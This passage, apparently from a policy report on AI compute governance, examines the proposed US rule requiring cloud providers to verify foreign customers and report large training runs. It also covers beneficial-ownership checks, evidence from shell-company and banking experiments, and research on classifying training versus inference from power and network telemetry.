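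| Trigger | Who must act | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A reportable deal, or knowledge of one | US provider reports to the Commerce Department | 15 days |
| The same, through a foreign reseller | Reseller reports to the US provider | 15 days |
| The same, through a foreign reseller | US provider passes the report on | 30 days from the deal |
| The department asks for more information | US provider | 15 days |
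| The provider learns that a report was wrong | US provider | 15 days |

The maximum civil penalty would be the greater of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. For an unreported training run that cost $140 million, the maximum would be $280 million. Wilful violations could also be crimes.

### A start-up that rents through a reseller

Suppose a start-up in Jakarta asks a reseller in Singapore for a free trial. The reseller gets its capacity from an American cloud provider. Two founders each own 40% of the start-up, and an investment fund owns the remaining 20%.

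The trial counts as an IaaS account, so the reseller collects the items in the table above for the company and both founders. The fund's stake is below 25%, so the reseller can ignore the people behind it unless one of them has substantial control. The reseller confirms from the company register that the start-up exists, but one founder's passport scan is unreadable. Depending on its program, the reseller might refuse the account, or it might open a trial on one server, monitor it and allow two weeks for a better scan. Once the scan arrives, the reseller completes its checks and files a copy. The American cloud provider plays no part in this process and need not learn the start-up's name.

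A year later the start-up decides to train a large model. On 1 May it signs a contract with the reseller for 32,500 H100s for 90 days, starting on 1 June. At 40% utilisation this comes to about 10²⁶ FLOP, which we assume just exceeds the threshold. The signed agreement is already reportable, so the reseller must report to the American cloud by 16 May, and the cloud must pass the report to the Commerce Department by 31 May, the day before training starts. If the cloud knows from its own dealings what the chips are for, it probably has to report by 16 May itself. If the department receives the report on 31 May and immediately asks for more details, the answers may arrive as late as 15 June, two weeks into the run.

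Suppose instead that the start-up rents the chips to run a finished model and switches to training on 1 June without telling anyone. The reseller notices on 10 July and has until 25 July to report it. But the cloud provider's 30 days run from the transaction, not from when anyone learns of it. If the switch made the deal reportable, then under a literal reading the provider's deadline passed on 1 July, before it had heard of the problem. BIS would presumably not have fined a provider for this, but the rule's wording needed fixing. If the reseller never notices the switch, the department may never learn of it.

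The report does not stop the training in either version, and the same would be true if the start-up were in Shanghai. The department could question the provider, recommend precautions or review the deal under separate rules on foreign technology, but the proposal has no step at which the department approves or refuses a training run.

### Objections to the drafting

BIS responded to the 2021 comments in its proposal. Companies had asked for flexibility, so BIS let each provider design its own program. Many commenters had hoped that good security practices could replace identity checks, and BIS created the exemption for them, although others had argued that exemptions would defeat the purpose of the 2021 order. Some had warned that foreign customers would move to foreign clouds if the US government could cut them off, so BIS required the Secretary to consider the competitive harm before cutting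 off access. BIS also noted the prediction that attackers would evade identity checks, but it proposed the checks anyway.

The agency has not answered the 2024 comments, because agencies normally respond when they issue the final rule. i2Coalition argued that the proposal had "fatal flaws" and that there was little evidence it would work. Its main complaint about the drafting was that the definition of an IaaS product could cover "virtually any service provided over the Internet" into which users enter information.

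Taken on its own, the definition is narrower than that, because the customer must be able to run software of its own choice, which rules out an ordinary web form. But BIS undermined this limit with its own examples, which include domain name resolvers, whose users don't install anything. The preamble also describes the definition as including all services in which a third party gives the customer access to hardware that the customer doesn't control, which is true of most of the internet. The trade group was right that a company could not tell from the document whether the rule applied to it. A final rule could have solved this by dropping the examples, or by covering only rented AI chips if training was the concern.

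### What remains in force in December 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, but Executive Order 13984, which he signed in 2021, still stands. The president must renew the national emergency behind it every year. President Trump did so in March 2025 and again in March 2026, when he told Congress that the emergency would continue beyond 1 April 2026 (White House, 2026). The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) lists Executive Order 13984 among the steps taken to deal with the emergency.

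| Part of the proposal | Order behind it | Does that order survive? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verifying foreign customers, records, exemptions | 13984 | Yes |
| Special measures | 13984 | Yes |
| Identity checks by foreign resellers | 14110 | No, though 13984 mentions sub-lessees |
| Reports on training large models | 14110 | No |

The Commerce Department could therefore still finalize the identity-check requirement, but it would probably need a new order or another legal basis to require the training reports. Without the reports, little in the proposal would deal specifically with AI.

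The department's 2024 agenda scheduled a final rule on the malicious use of US cloud services for that December, according to *In-Transit Shipments, Import Restrictions, Export Controls Among New Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The department did not issue the rule that month. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry for the proposal, *Cybersecurity Regulation in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024), lists no step after the comment period closed.

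The same law firm's summary of the 2026 agenda, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, does not list the cloud rule as pending, completed or withdrawn. The omission proves little because the summary covers only rules that affect trade, but the firm did include the cloud rule in 2024. The department has most likely shelved the proposal without formally withdrawing it.

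Executive Order 13984, the order still in force, directed the department to propose regulations, which it did in January 2024. The order does not require the department to finalize them. Because the proposed rule is not binding, American providers still have no duty under either order to verify who their foreign customers are.

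## Finding out who the customer is and who owns it

The 2024 proposal let each provider choose how to verify its customers. Banks already follow a fairly standard sequence of checks, which Egan and Heim adapted for cloud providers.

Suppose an AI company in Singapore wants to rent 2,000 AI chips from an American cloud provider. Its founder is a Chinese citizen who lives in Singapore. A holding company in the Cayman Islands owns all its shares. Many Asian start-ups use this arrangement because international investors are familiar with it. The founder owns 45% of the holding company, an investor in Beijing owns 20%, a venture fund owns 20% and employees own 15%.

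### The checks in order

The provider first confirms that the company exists by comparing its certificate of incorporation, registered address and tax number with Singapore's company register. This check is quick, but a shell company, which has no real business, would pass it as easily as a real company. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) puts the price of a shell company at between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. Setting one up online takes hours or days.

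Next the provider identifies the directors and beneficial owners. The Singapore register lists the directors and a single shareholder, the Cayman company. But a director may be a nominee who signs on someone else's behalf, and the Cayman Islands do not publish lists of shareholders. The provider therefore has to ask the customer for the holding company's share register and for the passports of the people behind it. Egan and Heim would also collect the company's articles, which set out how it makes decisions. The articles may let a small shareholder appoint directors or block decisions, which could amount to substantial control. Egan and Heim expected customers to already have most of this information, since their banks ask for it too.

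Indirect stakes count towards the 25% that makes someone a beneficial owner. The founder clearly qualifies. The Beijing investor's 20% is too small on its own, but suppose the investor also owns 30% of the venture fund:

20% + (30% × 20%) = 26%

That makes the investor a beneficial owner too, but the provider would discover it only by looking into the fund.

The provider also follows the chain of companies upwards to find the ultimate parent, the company that no other company controls. Here that is the Cayman company, even if the founder controls it, because a parent has to be a company.

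The provider then screens every name it has found against official lists. The main American ones are the Entity List and the Treasury Department's list of "specially designated nationals", with whom Americans generally may not do business. Screening software compares names, and many matches are false because thousands of people can share a common Chinese name once it is written in Latin letters. The software can also miss a listed company's new subsidiary, whose name may not be on any list. The Treasury partly deals with this by treating a company as blocked if blocked persons own at least half of it, but a provider can apply that rule only if it has traced the owners correctly.

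The provider has to repeat the checks when the facts change. If a company in Shenzhen buys 60% of the Cayman holding company a year later, the customer then has a Chinese ultimate parent. The Singapore register stays the same, because the Cayman company still owns all of the customer's shares, so a provider that re-checked only the customer would miss the change.

### Location, headquarters and control

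Whether the Singapore company counts as Chinese depends on the test.

A location test depends on where the customer is. The company passes because its registration, office and staff are in Singapore, while the Shanghai subsidiary of a German carmaker would fail.

A headquarters test depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its head office. The US government uses this test for exports of advanced chips. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), exporters need a licence to send such chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country (one under a US arms embargo, such as China), wherever the company itself is located. BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023 and later moved it into a broader rule. In 2025 it announced that it would not enforce that rule's new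 provisions, which left exporters unsure whether the older requirement still applied. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did.

The Singapore company probably passes the headquarters test, but the guidance doesn't explain how to decide where a headquarters is. The Cayman parent's registered office is likely to be a law firm's address rather than the place where the company is run. The headquarters is most naturally in Singapore if the founder and the other managers work there, but arguably in China if they spend most of their time in Shenzhen. Company registers don't record where managers spend their time.

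A control test depends on who owns or directs the company. The founder and the Beijing investor together own 71% of it, so it fails a test of control by Chinese citizens, but it may well pass a test of control by the Chinese state or by a company in China. Egan and Heim's list of warning signs includes owners with significant ties to a country of concern, so under their scheme the provider might have to report this customer but could still serve it.

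| Test | Facts about the Singapore company | Does it count as Chinese? | What would change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location | Office, staff and registration in Singapore | No | Moving to China |
| Headquarters | Cayman parent, managed from Singapore | Probably not | Managers working from Shenzhen, or a Chinese company buying the parent |
| Control | Chinese citizens own 71% | Yes, if citizenship is what counts | The founder changing citizenship or selling shares |

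The location test is the easiest to apply and to evade, since a Chinese developer only has to open an office abroad. The headquarters test covers ordinary foreign subsidiaries but misses a company whose Chinese owners have moved its management out of China. A control test would catch that company, along with many harmless businesses founded by Chinese emigrants. It also depends most on reliable information about owners, which banks have found hard to get.

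### An experiment with anonymous companies

The best evidence on ownership checks comes from an experiment that political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman ran in 2010–11 and repeated in 2020–21. They tested corporate service providers, which set up companies for clients and, under international standards, should identify the real owner.

In the first round, the researchers invented 21 consultants from different countries and sent 7,146 email inquiries in their names to nearly 3,800 firms found through Google. Each email gave common reasons for wanting a company, such as limiting liability, reducing tax and keeping business confidential. It then asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. The researchers randomly varied the customer's nationality and other details to make some customers look riskier than others. Some customers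 in the original report, *Global Shell Games*, appeared to be corrupt officials or terrorist financiers.

Findley and colleagues sorted the replies by whether the firm required photo identification, and whether the copy had to be authenticated.

| Response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Authenticated identification required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
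| Ordinary copy accepted | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identification required | 8.7% | 10% |

Of the firms that replied in the first round, 22% asked for no identification. A customer would have needed to approach about 11 firms on average to get an offer of an untraceable company in the first round, and about 10 in the second. That difference is too small to mean much, especially as the researchers used a different list of firms the second time. But there was no sign of improvement over a decade when governments were tightening their ownership rules.

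Firms in rich countries were worse at identifying customers than those in tax havens. It took about 10 approaches to get an untraceable company in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and more than 25 in offshore centres. American firms seldom replied, but 274 of their 660 replies offered a company without requiring identification. Allred, Findley and colleagues also found, in *Anonymous shell companies*, that OECD firms were significantly less compliant.

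The experiment recorded what firms offered by email, and some might have asked for a passport before completing a sale. It still suggests that a cloud provider can't assume anyone verified a company's owner when the company was formed, even in a well-regulated country.

The firms also treated risky customers much like harmless ones. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) found the same problem at banks. They formed shell companies with different risk profiles and used them to ask all the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. The banks' response rates, offers and identity checks differed only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies. The amount of money on offer also made little difference. One explanation they give is that banks follow routines instead of weighing risks and rewards.

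The cloud proposals rely on providers to look harder at customers who seem suspicious. If banks rarely do this after decades of practice, a cloud provider's sales staff may not either. A fixed requirement might work better because it leaves less to the provider's judgement. For example, a rule could require authenticated identification for the owners of every company that rents more than 1,000 chips.

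### Ownership registers and forged documents

Providers would rely less on what customers tell them if governments kept reliable records of who owns companies. When Findley and colleagues wrote their 2022 paper, Britain's public register accepted declarations of ownership without proof, and its entries included a Mr Jesus Christ living in "Heaven". Britain has since begun to require directors and owners to verify their identities.

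The United States, by contrast, has narrowed its ownership reporting rules. The Corporate Transparency Act required many companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, starting in January 2024. *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), an interim rule FinCEN issued in March of that year, exempted American companies. In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent and announced it would delete the information Americans had already supplied.

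According to Morrison Foerster's summary, *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, the duty now applies only to certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States. They still have to report their foreign owners. In October 2026 the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption, arguing that FinCEN had effectively rewritten the law. They also challenged the planned deletion, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

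If a Chinese developer forms a Delaware company and rents chips through it, the company no longer has to tell FinCEN who owns it. Under the 2024 cloud proposal, the provider would have to find out whether the company had a foreign beneficial owner, but it might have little evidence beyond the customer's own statement. Only authorities and, with the customer's consent, financial institutions could use FinCEN's database, so the exemption doesn't take away information that cloud providers could have checked. It does deprive investigators of a record they might later want to compare with what the customer told its cloud provider.

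AI has also made it easier to invent an owner. Image generators can produce a convincing scan of a passport for someone who doesn't exist. Providers can ask applicants to appear on video, but software can replace a face in live video too.

The shell-company experiment gives a rough idea of how much forgery could matter. The researchers counted a company as untraceable only if the firm asked for no identification, but a firm that accepts an ordinary copy of a passport would presumably also accept a good forgery. Adding those firms raises the share from 10% to about 19% in the 2020–21 round, so a customer with a forged scan would need about five approaches instead of ten.

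A provider can check that a modern passport is genuine by reading its chip, which holds data that the issuing government has digitally signed. This doesn't show that the passport's holder owns the company, because a criminal can pay someone with a genuine passport to pose as the owner.

### What the banking rules cost and recover

The main American law against money laundering is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that complying with it cost 11 banks between $14,000 and $21 million each in 2018. ABA Banking Journal's *GAO Estimates Bank Costs for AML/BSA Compliance* (2020) puts this at 0.4% to 2.4% of their operating expenses, with small banks tending to spend a larger share. On average, 29% of the compliance cost was for customer due diligence.

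The ABA Banking Journal reported that the checks cost an average of $15 per new account, with a range of $5 to $44. Companies cost more to check than individuals. Napier AI, a seller of compliance software, cites GAO's example of a large bank that spent $3.7 million on ownership checks in a year when it opened 36,000 accounts for companies and similar entities, or about $103 per account.

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial crime compliance cost $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), the researcher Ronald Pol estimated that authorities intercept only about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1%. By this estimate, businesses spend about $100 on compliance for every dollar recovered. Pol warned in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that the data were too poor for definitive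 findings.

European figures are higher but still low. Europol's *Does crime still pay?* (2016) puts the share of criminal profits confiscated in the EU between 2010 and 2014 at 1.1%. It was still below 2% in January 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%*. These percentages all depend on guesses about criminals' total earnings, so a tenfold difference between them isn't surprising.

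Recovered money is also an incomplete measure of success, because it leaves out the crimes that the rules deter and the convictions they help secure. In *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, Nazzari and Reuter (2025) reviewed the wider evidence. They found no evidence that money laundering was declining or becoming harder or more expensive, but found that the system helps the authorities prosecute criminal enterprises. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's summary of the review, *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), reports from banks often corroborate evidence against drug traffickers and people smugglers.

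Even if cloud checks identified both groups equally well, they would be more useful against cyberattackers than against a rival state's AI developers. Police can use a customer file to identify an attacker months after the attack. But if a provider finds out who really owns a training run months later, it is too late to deny that owner the computing power, though the information could help to prevent the next run.

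A bank's checks can fail even when its paperwork is in order. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiracy to commit money laundering and faced penalties of more than $3 billion. According to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026), prosecutors found that it had failed to monitor $18.3 trillion of transactions over a decade, yet its compliance program had remained adequate on paper. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed to judge banks more by results and less by procedure. The 2024 cloud proposal relies on written programs and annual certifications, the procedural approach that FinCEN now wants to change.

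### The Bank of Boston case

The Bank of Boston case, which Egan and Heim cited to argue for real fines, is better evidence that penalties can change behaviour. According to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (1986), the Treasury imposed civil penalties on only seven institutions between 1970 and 1985, totalling about $800,000. Bank examiners were supposed to find violations, but a Treasury official told Congress in 1980 that they had missed serious ones at a number of banks. The Treasury didn't know how many institutions the examiners had visited.

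On 7 February 1985 the First National Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report $1.22 billion in cash transactions with nine foreign banks. The Los Angeles Times (1985) described the bank's $500,000 fine as the largest ever for violating the currency laws, although it was only 0.04% of the unreported cash.

Banks filed about 68,000 reports of large cash transactions that January, 130,000 in May and 255,000 in December. The monthly number had already roughly doubled by June, when the first civil penalties after the Boston case came, so publicity about the case seems to have been enough to frighten other banks. Dozens of institutions voluntarily reported possible violations. GAO did not try to prove that enforcement caused the increase, but Treasury and tax officials were convinced that it had.

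The government wasn't ready to handle the resulting reports. The data centre that processed them could handle about 60,000 a month, and its backlog grew from 196,000 in January 1985 to 1.3 million by March 1986. The new Treasury office overseeing the Act had four professional positions, two of them vacant. If a cloud regulator frightened providers into reporting every doubtful customer, it would need enough staff to read the reports.

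### How far the comparison with banks holds

The comparison with banking works best for the largest cloud customers. A bank in the *Banking bad?* experiment received an email from a stranger and had little reason to spend time on it. A cloud provider is in contact with a large customer for months, so it has many chances to notice that the people giving instructions are not the people named on the forms.

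It can also afford a thorough check. A $50,000 investigation into the customer's owners would add less than 0.04% to the price of the $140 million training run described earlier. A bank with millions of customers can't do that for each of them.

Cloud providers have the same conflict of interest as banks, because both lose revenue when they turn away a suspicious customer. Almost every large American and western European bank has paid fines over money laundering, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog, and some of the cases involved boards of directors. The temptation to keep a suspicious customer could be stronger for a small GPU firm if that customer rents half of its chips.

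Investigators would have fewer sources of information in the cloud than in banking. A payment between two banks leaves a record at both, so an investigator who finds one record can look for the other. Renting a chip leaves a usage record only with the provider and perhaps a reseller. Banking authorities also exchange intelligence across borders through the Egmont Group, which Egan and Heim describe as a network of 166 national financial intelligence units, but cloud regulators have no such network.

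Banks also have supervisors with long experience. Three of the agencies that enforced the Bank Secrecy Act examined 6,727 institutions in 1985 and found violations at 1,103. The federal budget for 2024 gave FinCEN $229 million and funding for 350 staff. BIS has experience investigating exporters, but no agency routinely examines how American cloud providers identify their customers. A new supervisor would have to train its examiners and decide what a good check is before it could find out which providers were failing.

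## Estimating what rented chips are being used for

A provider that has correctly traced a customer's owners still doesn't know what the customer is doing with the chips. A duty to report large training runs, like the one BIS proposed in 2024, achieves little if the provider can't recognise one. The provider could find out by reading the customer's code and data, but providers generally promise not to do that unless the customer agrees, the law compels them or they have to fix a fault. They can still infer something about a customer's workload from the chip-hours, electricity use and network traffic they already record.

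### Four roles for cloud providers

Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments should use cloud providers as intermediaries, much as they use airlines to check passengers' identities and refuse boarding. In this proposal, cloud providers would act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

A cloud provider acting as a securer protects customers' models from theft. Providers already guard their buildings and networks. Heim and colleagues thought this was probably enough to stop opportunistic attackers, at least for customers who also look after their own security, but almost certainly not enough to stop state-backed hackers. A provider acting as a record keeper stores usage data that could help investigators after an accident or a crime. Regulators could see general usage figures on request, but the details would stay confidential unless a legal case required them.

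A provider acting as a verifier checks what customers say about their computing use. For example, a customer whose total use is above a reporting threshold might say it trained several small models and no large one. The provider would then check that claim against its usage records. It could check most customers occasionally, as in tax audits, and monitor the riskiest continuously.

An enforcer slows or cuts off a customer's access. Heim and colleagues wanted to keep enforcement separate from verification. Police intelligence may justify cutting off a customer whose records look normal, and a violation that the provider discovers may only need to be reported.

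They rated record keeping and closing accounts as highly feasible, since providers already do both. Verification is harder because the provider has to estimate how much computation the customer performed ("compute accounting") and what kind of work it was ("workload classification").

### Compute accounting

For the simplest estimate, the provider needs only the customer's bill. It multiplies the chip-hours billed by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation, as in the earlier examples. The table shows the results for 32,500 H100s rented for 90 days, with the same number of chip-hours in every row.

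| Assumptions | FLOP used for training |
| --- | --- |
| 40% utilisation, 16-bit numbers, all for training | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| The same, but 30% utilisation | 7.5 × 10²⁵ |
| The same, but 50% utilisation | 1.25 × 10²⁶ |
| The same, but 8-bit numbers | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |
| The same, but half the time went on other work | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Lowest combination | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Highest combination | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

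The highest figure is nearly seven times the lowest, and a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP falls between them. Specialists' estimates differ too. Heim and colleagues wrote that reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation. At the 16-bit speed used in the table, about 38,000 would be enough.

A customer's bill is more reliable for ruling that customer out. Even at full speed on 8-bit numbers, an H100 needs about 14 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁶ operations (ignoring its faster mode for skipping zeros). A customer that has used fewer chip-hours can't have crossed the threshold at that provider.

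Heim and colleagues also wanted providers to track the computing speed available to each customer, because a customer may split a job among several providers. When four clouds shared the 32,500-chip job, each recorded only a quarter of the threshold. But each provider could see on the first day that its 8,100 chips were fast enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP within a year. Providers also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, which may show whether machines elsewhere are taking part in the same training run.

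A provider can reduce the error by measuring utilisation instead of assuming it. AI chips have counters that record how many instructions they execute and how much data moves through their memory. But even a perfect count would include operations that don't advance the training. For example, many training programs recalculate intermediate results to save memory. A rule with a FLOP threshold therefore has to specify whether these extra operations count towards it.

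The counters also have to be trustworthy. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, warn that whoever controls a machine's software can falsify its readings or replay old ones. The customer controls the software on a bare-metal machine, so the provider is safer relying on measurements from the power supply and the network.

A chip's power draw is easy to measure but hard to convert into FLOP. It is roughly the energy per operation multiplied by the operations per second, plus some overhead, and the energy per operation changes with the number format, the voltage and even the numbers being multiplied. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) conclude in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone put only a weak limit on total computation when someone is trying to hide part of it, but that the limit is much tighter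 if an inspector can re-run the declared work.

### What training looks like from outside

In each training step, the chips run a batch of examples through the model, work backwards to find how each weight should change, and update the weights. When thousands of chips train one model together, they have to combine their results at the end of every step, and power use drops and network traffic surges while they do. In a large cluster this cycle takes about a second and repeats for weeks.

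In a service that answers users' questions (inference), requests arrive irregularly, the load changes through the day, and answers go out over the internet. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as thousands of chips running at or near full power for days or months, and the load from inference as varying at random. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which inference left about 21% of the power capacity unused, while training left only about 3% because the chips all peak together.

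Heim and colleagues listed four signs of a very large training run as of 2024. The customer uses tens of thousands of chips, keeps them steadily busy, sends data between them in characteristic patterns and exchanges little data with the outside world.

In one proposal, a provider would first list the hardware it offers that could train a leading model. It would then record examples of different kinds of work on that hardware and use them to build a classifier, a program that sorts new jobs into categories. Customers would declare what they intended to do, and the provider would compare each declaration with the classifier's output. Staff would look into doubtful cases.

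### Experiments with classifiers

Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that recognised which of ten model designs a job used, with 95% accuracy on a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. Telling training from inference is a different task. The researchers who recorded such datasets had also mostly run the jobs themselves, so the jobs were probably more uniform than those of real customers.

The best evidence from a working cloud concerns network traffic. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Huawei Cloud has used since October 2024 to find out why customers' training jobs are running slowly. The system reads only the network switches' records of which machines exchanged data, when, and how much. Chips that communicate with one another must belong to the same job, and the sizes and timing of the transfers show how the customer has divided the model among them. With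 one minute of data, the system identified every job and how it was divided. However, it ran on a platform dedicated to training language models, so it had to tell training jobs apart but did not have to distinguish training from other kinds of work.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia GPU and recorded nine basic readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. On types of GPU left out of its training data, it was at least 99.4% accurate for each type.

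A static measurement, the amount of arithmetic done per unit of data moved, did much worse. Rahman and Tajdari calculated it for 286 set-ups that were not training, and 35% of them fell within the range typical of training, so a classifier has to look at how activity changes over time. Their experiments used at most eight GPUs in one machine and did not include services with many simultaneous users, which are a large part of what commercial clouds run.

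Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the samples into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. This method doesn't depend on the machine's own software, but somebody has to install and guard the sensors.

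One power meter could instead cover a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a data centre's power use and searched it for the rhythm of training steps. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases, but needed at least two meter readings a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham have not yet tested it on a real data centre, where batteries that smooth the power supply might hide the rhythm completely. The method also can't easily show how large a training run is.

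Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether a chip was running what the customer declared, rather than trying to detect training directly. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 and built a monitor that was fitted to the declared work alone and raised an alarm whenever the current differed from it. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for most of that time and ran inference for only about half an hour, so the false alarm rate on a busy chip could be much higher. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, so an unannounced physics simulation would set it off too.

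| Study | Data | Result without disguise | Did it test disguised training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jiang and colleagues | Network records from a working cloud | 100% of training jobs identified | No |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from up to 8 GPUs | 98.2% accuracy (disguised runs included) | Yes: 43–87% on the hardest new cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in one H200 | 97% accuracy | Yes: 48–88% on the hardest, at least 98% with an added rule |
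| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a data centre | At least 96% detected | Yes: at least 87% caught within a day |
| Kimpson | Current in one H200 | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | Yes, but none designed to beat his monitor |

### Customers who disguise their work

In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, accuracy rose to 100% once the classifier was trained on examples of a given disguise. The low figures in the table come from new disguises, and the lowest come from tests in which the people hiding the training could study an earlier version of the classifier. Providers therefore have a reason to keep the details of their classifiers secret, although secrecy makes it harder for customers to challenge a mistake.

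Disguising a training run also makes it slower and more expensive. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. The most effective disguise in the data-centre simulation needed 93% more computation to reach the same result in a small-scale test. If that held for a training run that normally costs $140 million, disguising it would add about $130 million. No company would pay that just to avoid paperwork, but one that couldn't legally rent the chips at all might.

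These tests all assume that whoever takes the measurements is honest. A provider that wants to keep a suspicious customer may prefer not to find anything, and it controls its own records. To guard against dishonest hardware owners, Rahman and Tajdari propose protecting the chip's readings from tampering, signing them with a key built into the hardware, and checking that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

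### False alarms among ordinary customers

The value of a classifier with 98% accuracy depends on how rare large training runs are. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training jobs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other jobs. About 97% of its flags were correct, largely because 62% of the jobs in their dataset were training.

Suppose a cloud provider has 10,000 customers who rent AI chips. Ten of them are training very large models, and the others are running finished models, rendering films or simulating the weather. The second column of the table applies the same error rates to all 10,000 customers, and the third applies them only to the 200 with the most chips.

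| | All customers | The 200 largest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large training runs | 10 | 10 |
| Other customers | 9,990 | 190 |
| Training runs flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Other customers flagged | 306 | 6 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 3% | 63% |

If the provider checked everyone, 97% of the customers it flagged would be innocent. Checking only large customers makes the flags far more useful without any improvement to the classifier. For flags to be as reliable across all 10,000 customers, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.06%, a fiftieth of the measured rate. The example also understates the problem of checking everyone, because many small customers do train models. The classifier would correctly flag them as training, but the provider would still need compute accounting to see that their models are small.

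The provider can also repeat the test. Rahman and Tajdari's main results used 30-second samples, and a day contains 2,880 of them. At an error rate of 3.06%, testing every sample would produce about 88 false flags a day for each ordinary customer. If the errors were random, the provider could ignore isolated flags and act only when most of a day's samples looked like training. But the errors probably cluster on customers whose normal work resembles training, and watching those customers for longer won't clear them.

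Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives each sample a probability of being training, and the user decides how high it must be to count. They expect a regulator to set the threshold low to catch every run, and a provider to set it higher to avoid wrongly accusing its customers. Heim and colleagues thought even a 5% error rate might be too high, given what could happen to a customer wrongly reported to the government. But with six doubtful cases among 200 large customers, the provider can ask each of the six what it is doing before reporting anyone.

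### Why training and inference are becoming harder to tell apart

Some inference resembles training. Before a language model answers, it processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip about as busy as training does. Large clouds sometimes dedicate whole groups of servers to this step. Kimpson took two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp and ran them on ordinary prompt processing. One labelled all of it as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% but completely missed one form of disguised training. Kimpson and colleagues also say that bulk jobs, such as running a model over millions of documents overnight, can have a steady rhythm like that of training.

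Reinforcement learning can make training look like inference, because the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and generating those attempts is inference. Suppose a developer rents 5,000 chips and uses 4,000 to generate attempts and 1,000 to update the model. A classifier that examines each chip separately might label 80% of them as inference. A provider that counted only the chips labelled as training would then miss most of the computation that went into the new model.

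Network records could help a provider recognise reinforcement learning, because the 4,000 chips must regularly receive the updated model from the other 1,000. But those transfers could be less frequent than in ordinary training, and the two groups of chips could belong to different providers. None of the four classification experiments from 2026 included reinforcement learning, so their accuracy figures provide little evidence of how well a provider would recognise it.

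*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules, partly because inference can now replace some training. A regulator could avoid having to distinguish the two by counting all the computation that a large customer uses, but this would cover many companies that only run finished models. Other rules, such as the exemption for recommender systems in the US licence rule of November 2026, would still require some judgement about the type of work.

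### Confidential computing

Customers who don't want to rely on the provider's promise not to look at their data can use confidential computing. It uses a protected area inside the processor, called a trusted execution environment, to keep code and data secret even from the provider's administrators while the chip works on them. Nvidia's H100 and recent server processors from AMD and Intel have this feature, and by 2024 cloud providers were increasingly offering it.

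The protection covers the model's weights, the training data and the code. It doesn't hide the number of chips, the hours of use or the electricity bill, so a provider can still do basic compute accounting. It may still be able to classify the work from power and network traffic, since those methods don't require reading the data. But the provider can no longer inspect the code when those measurements are inconclusive.

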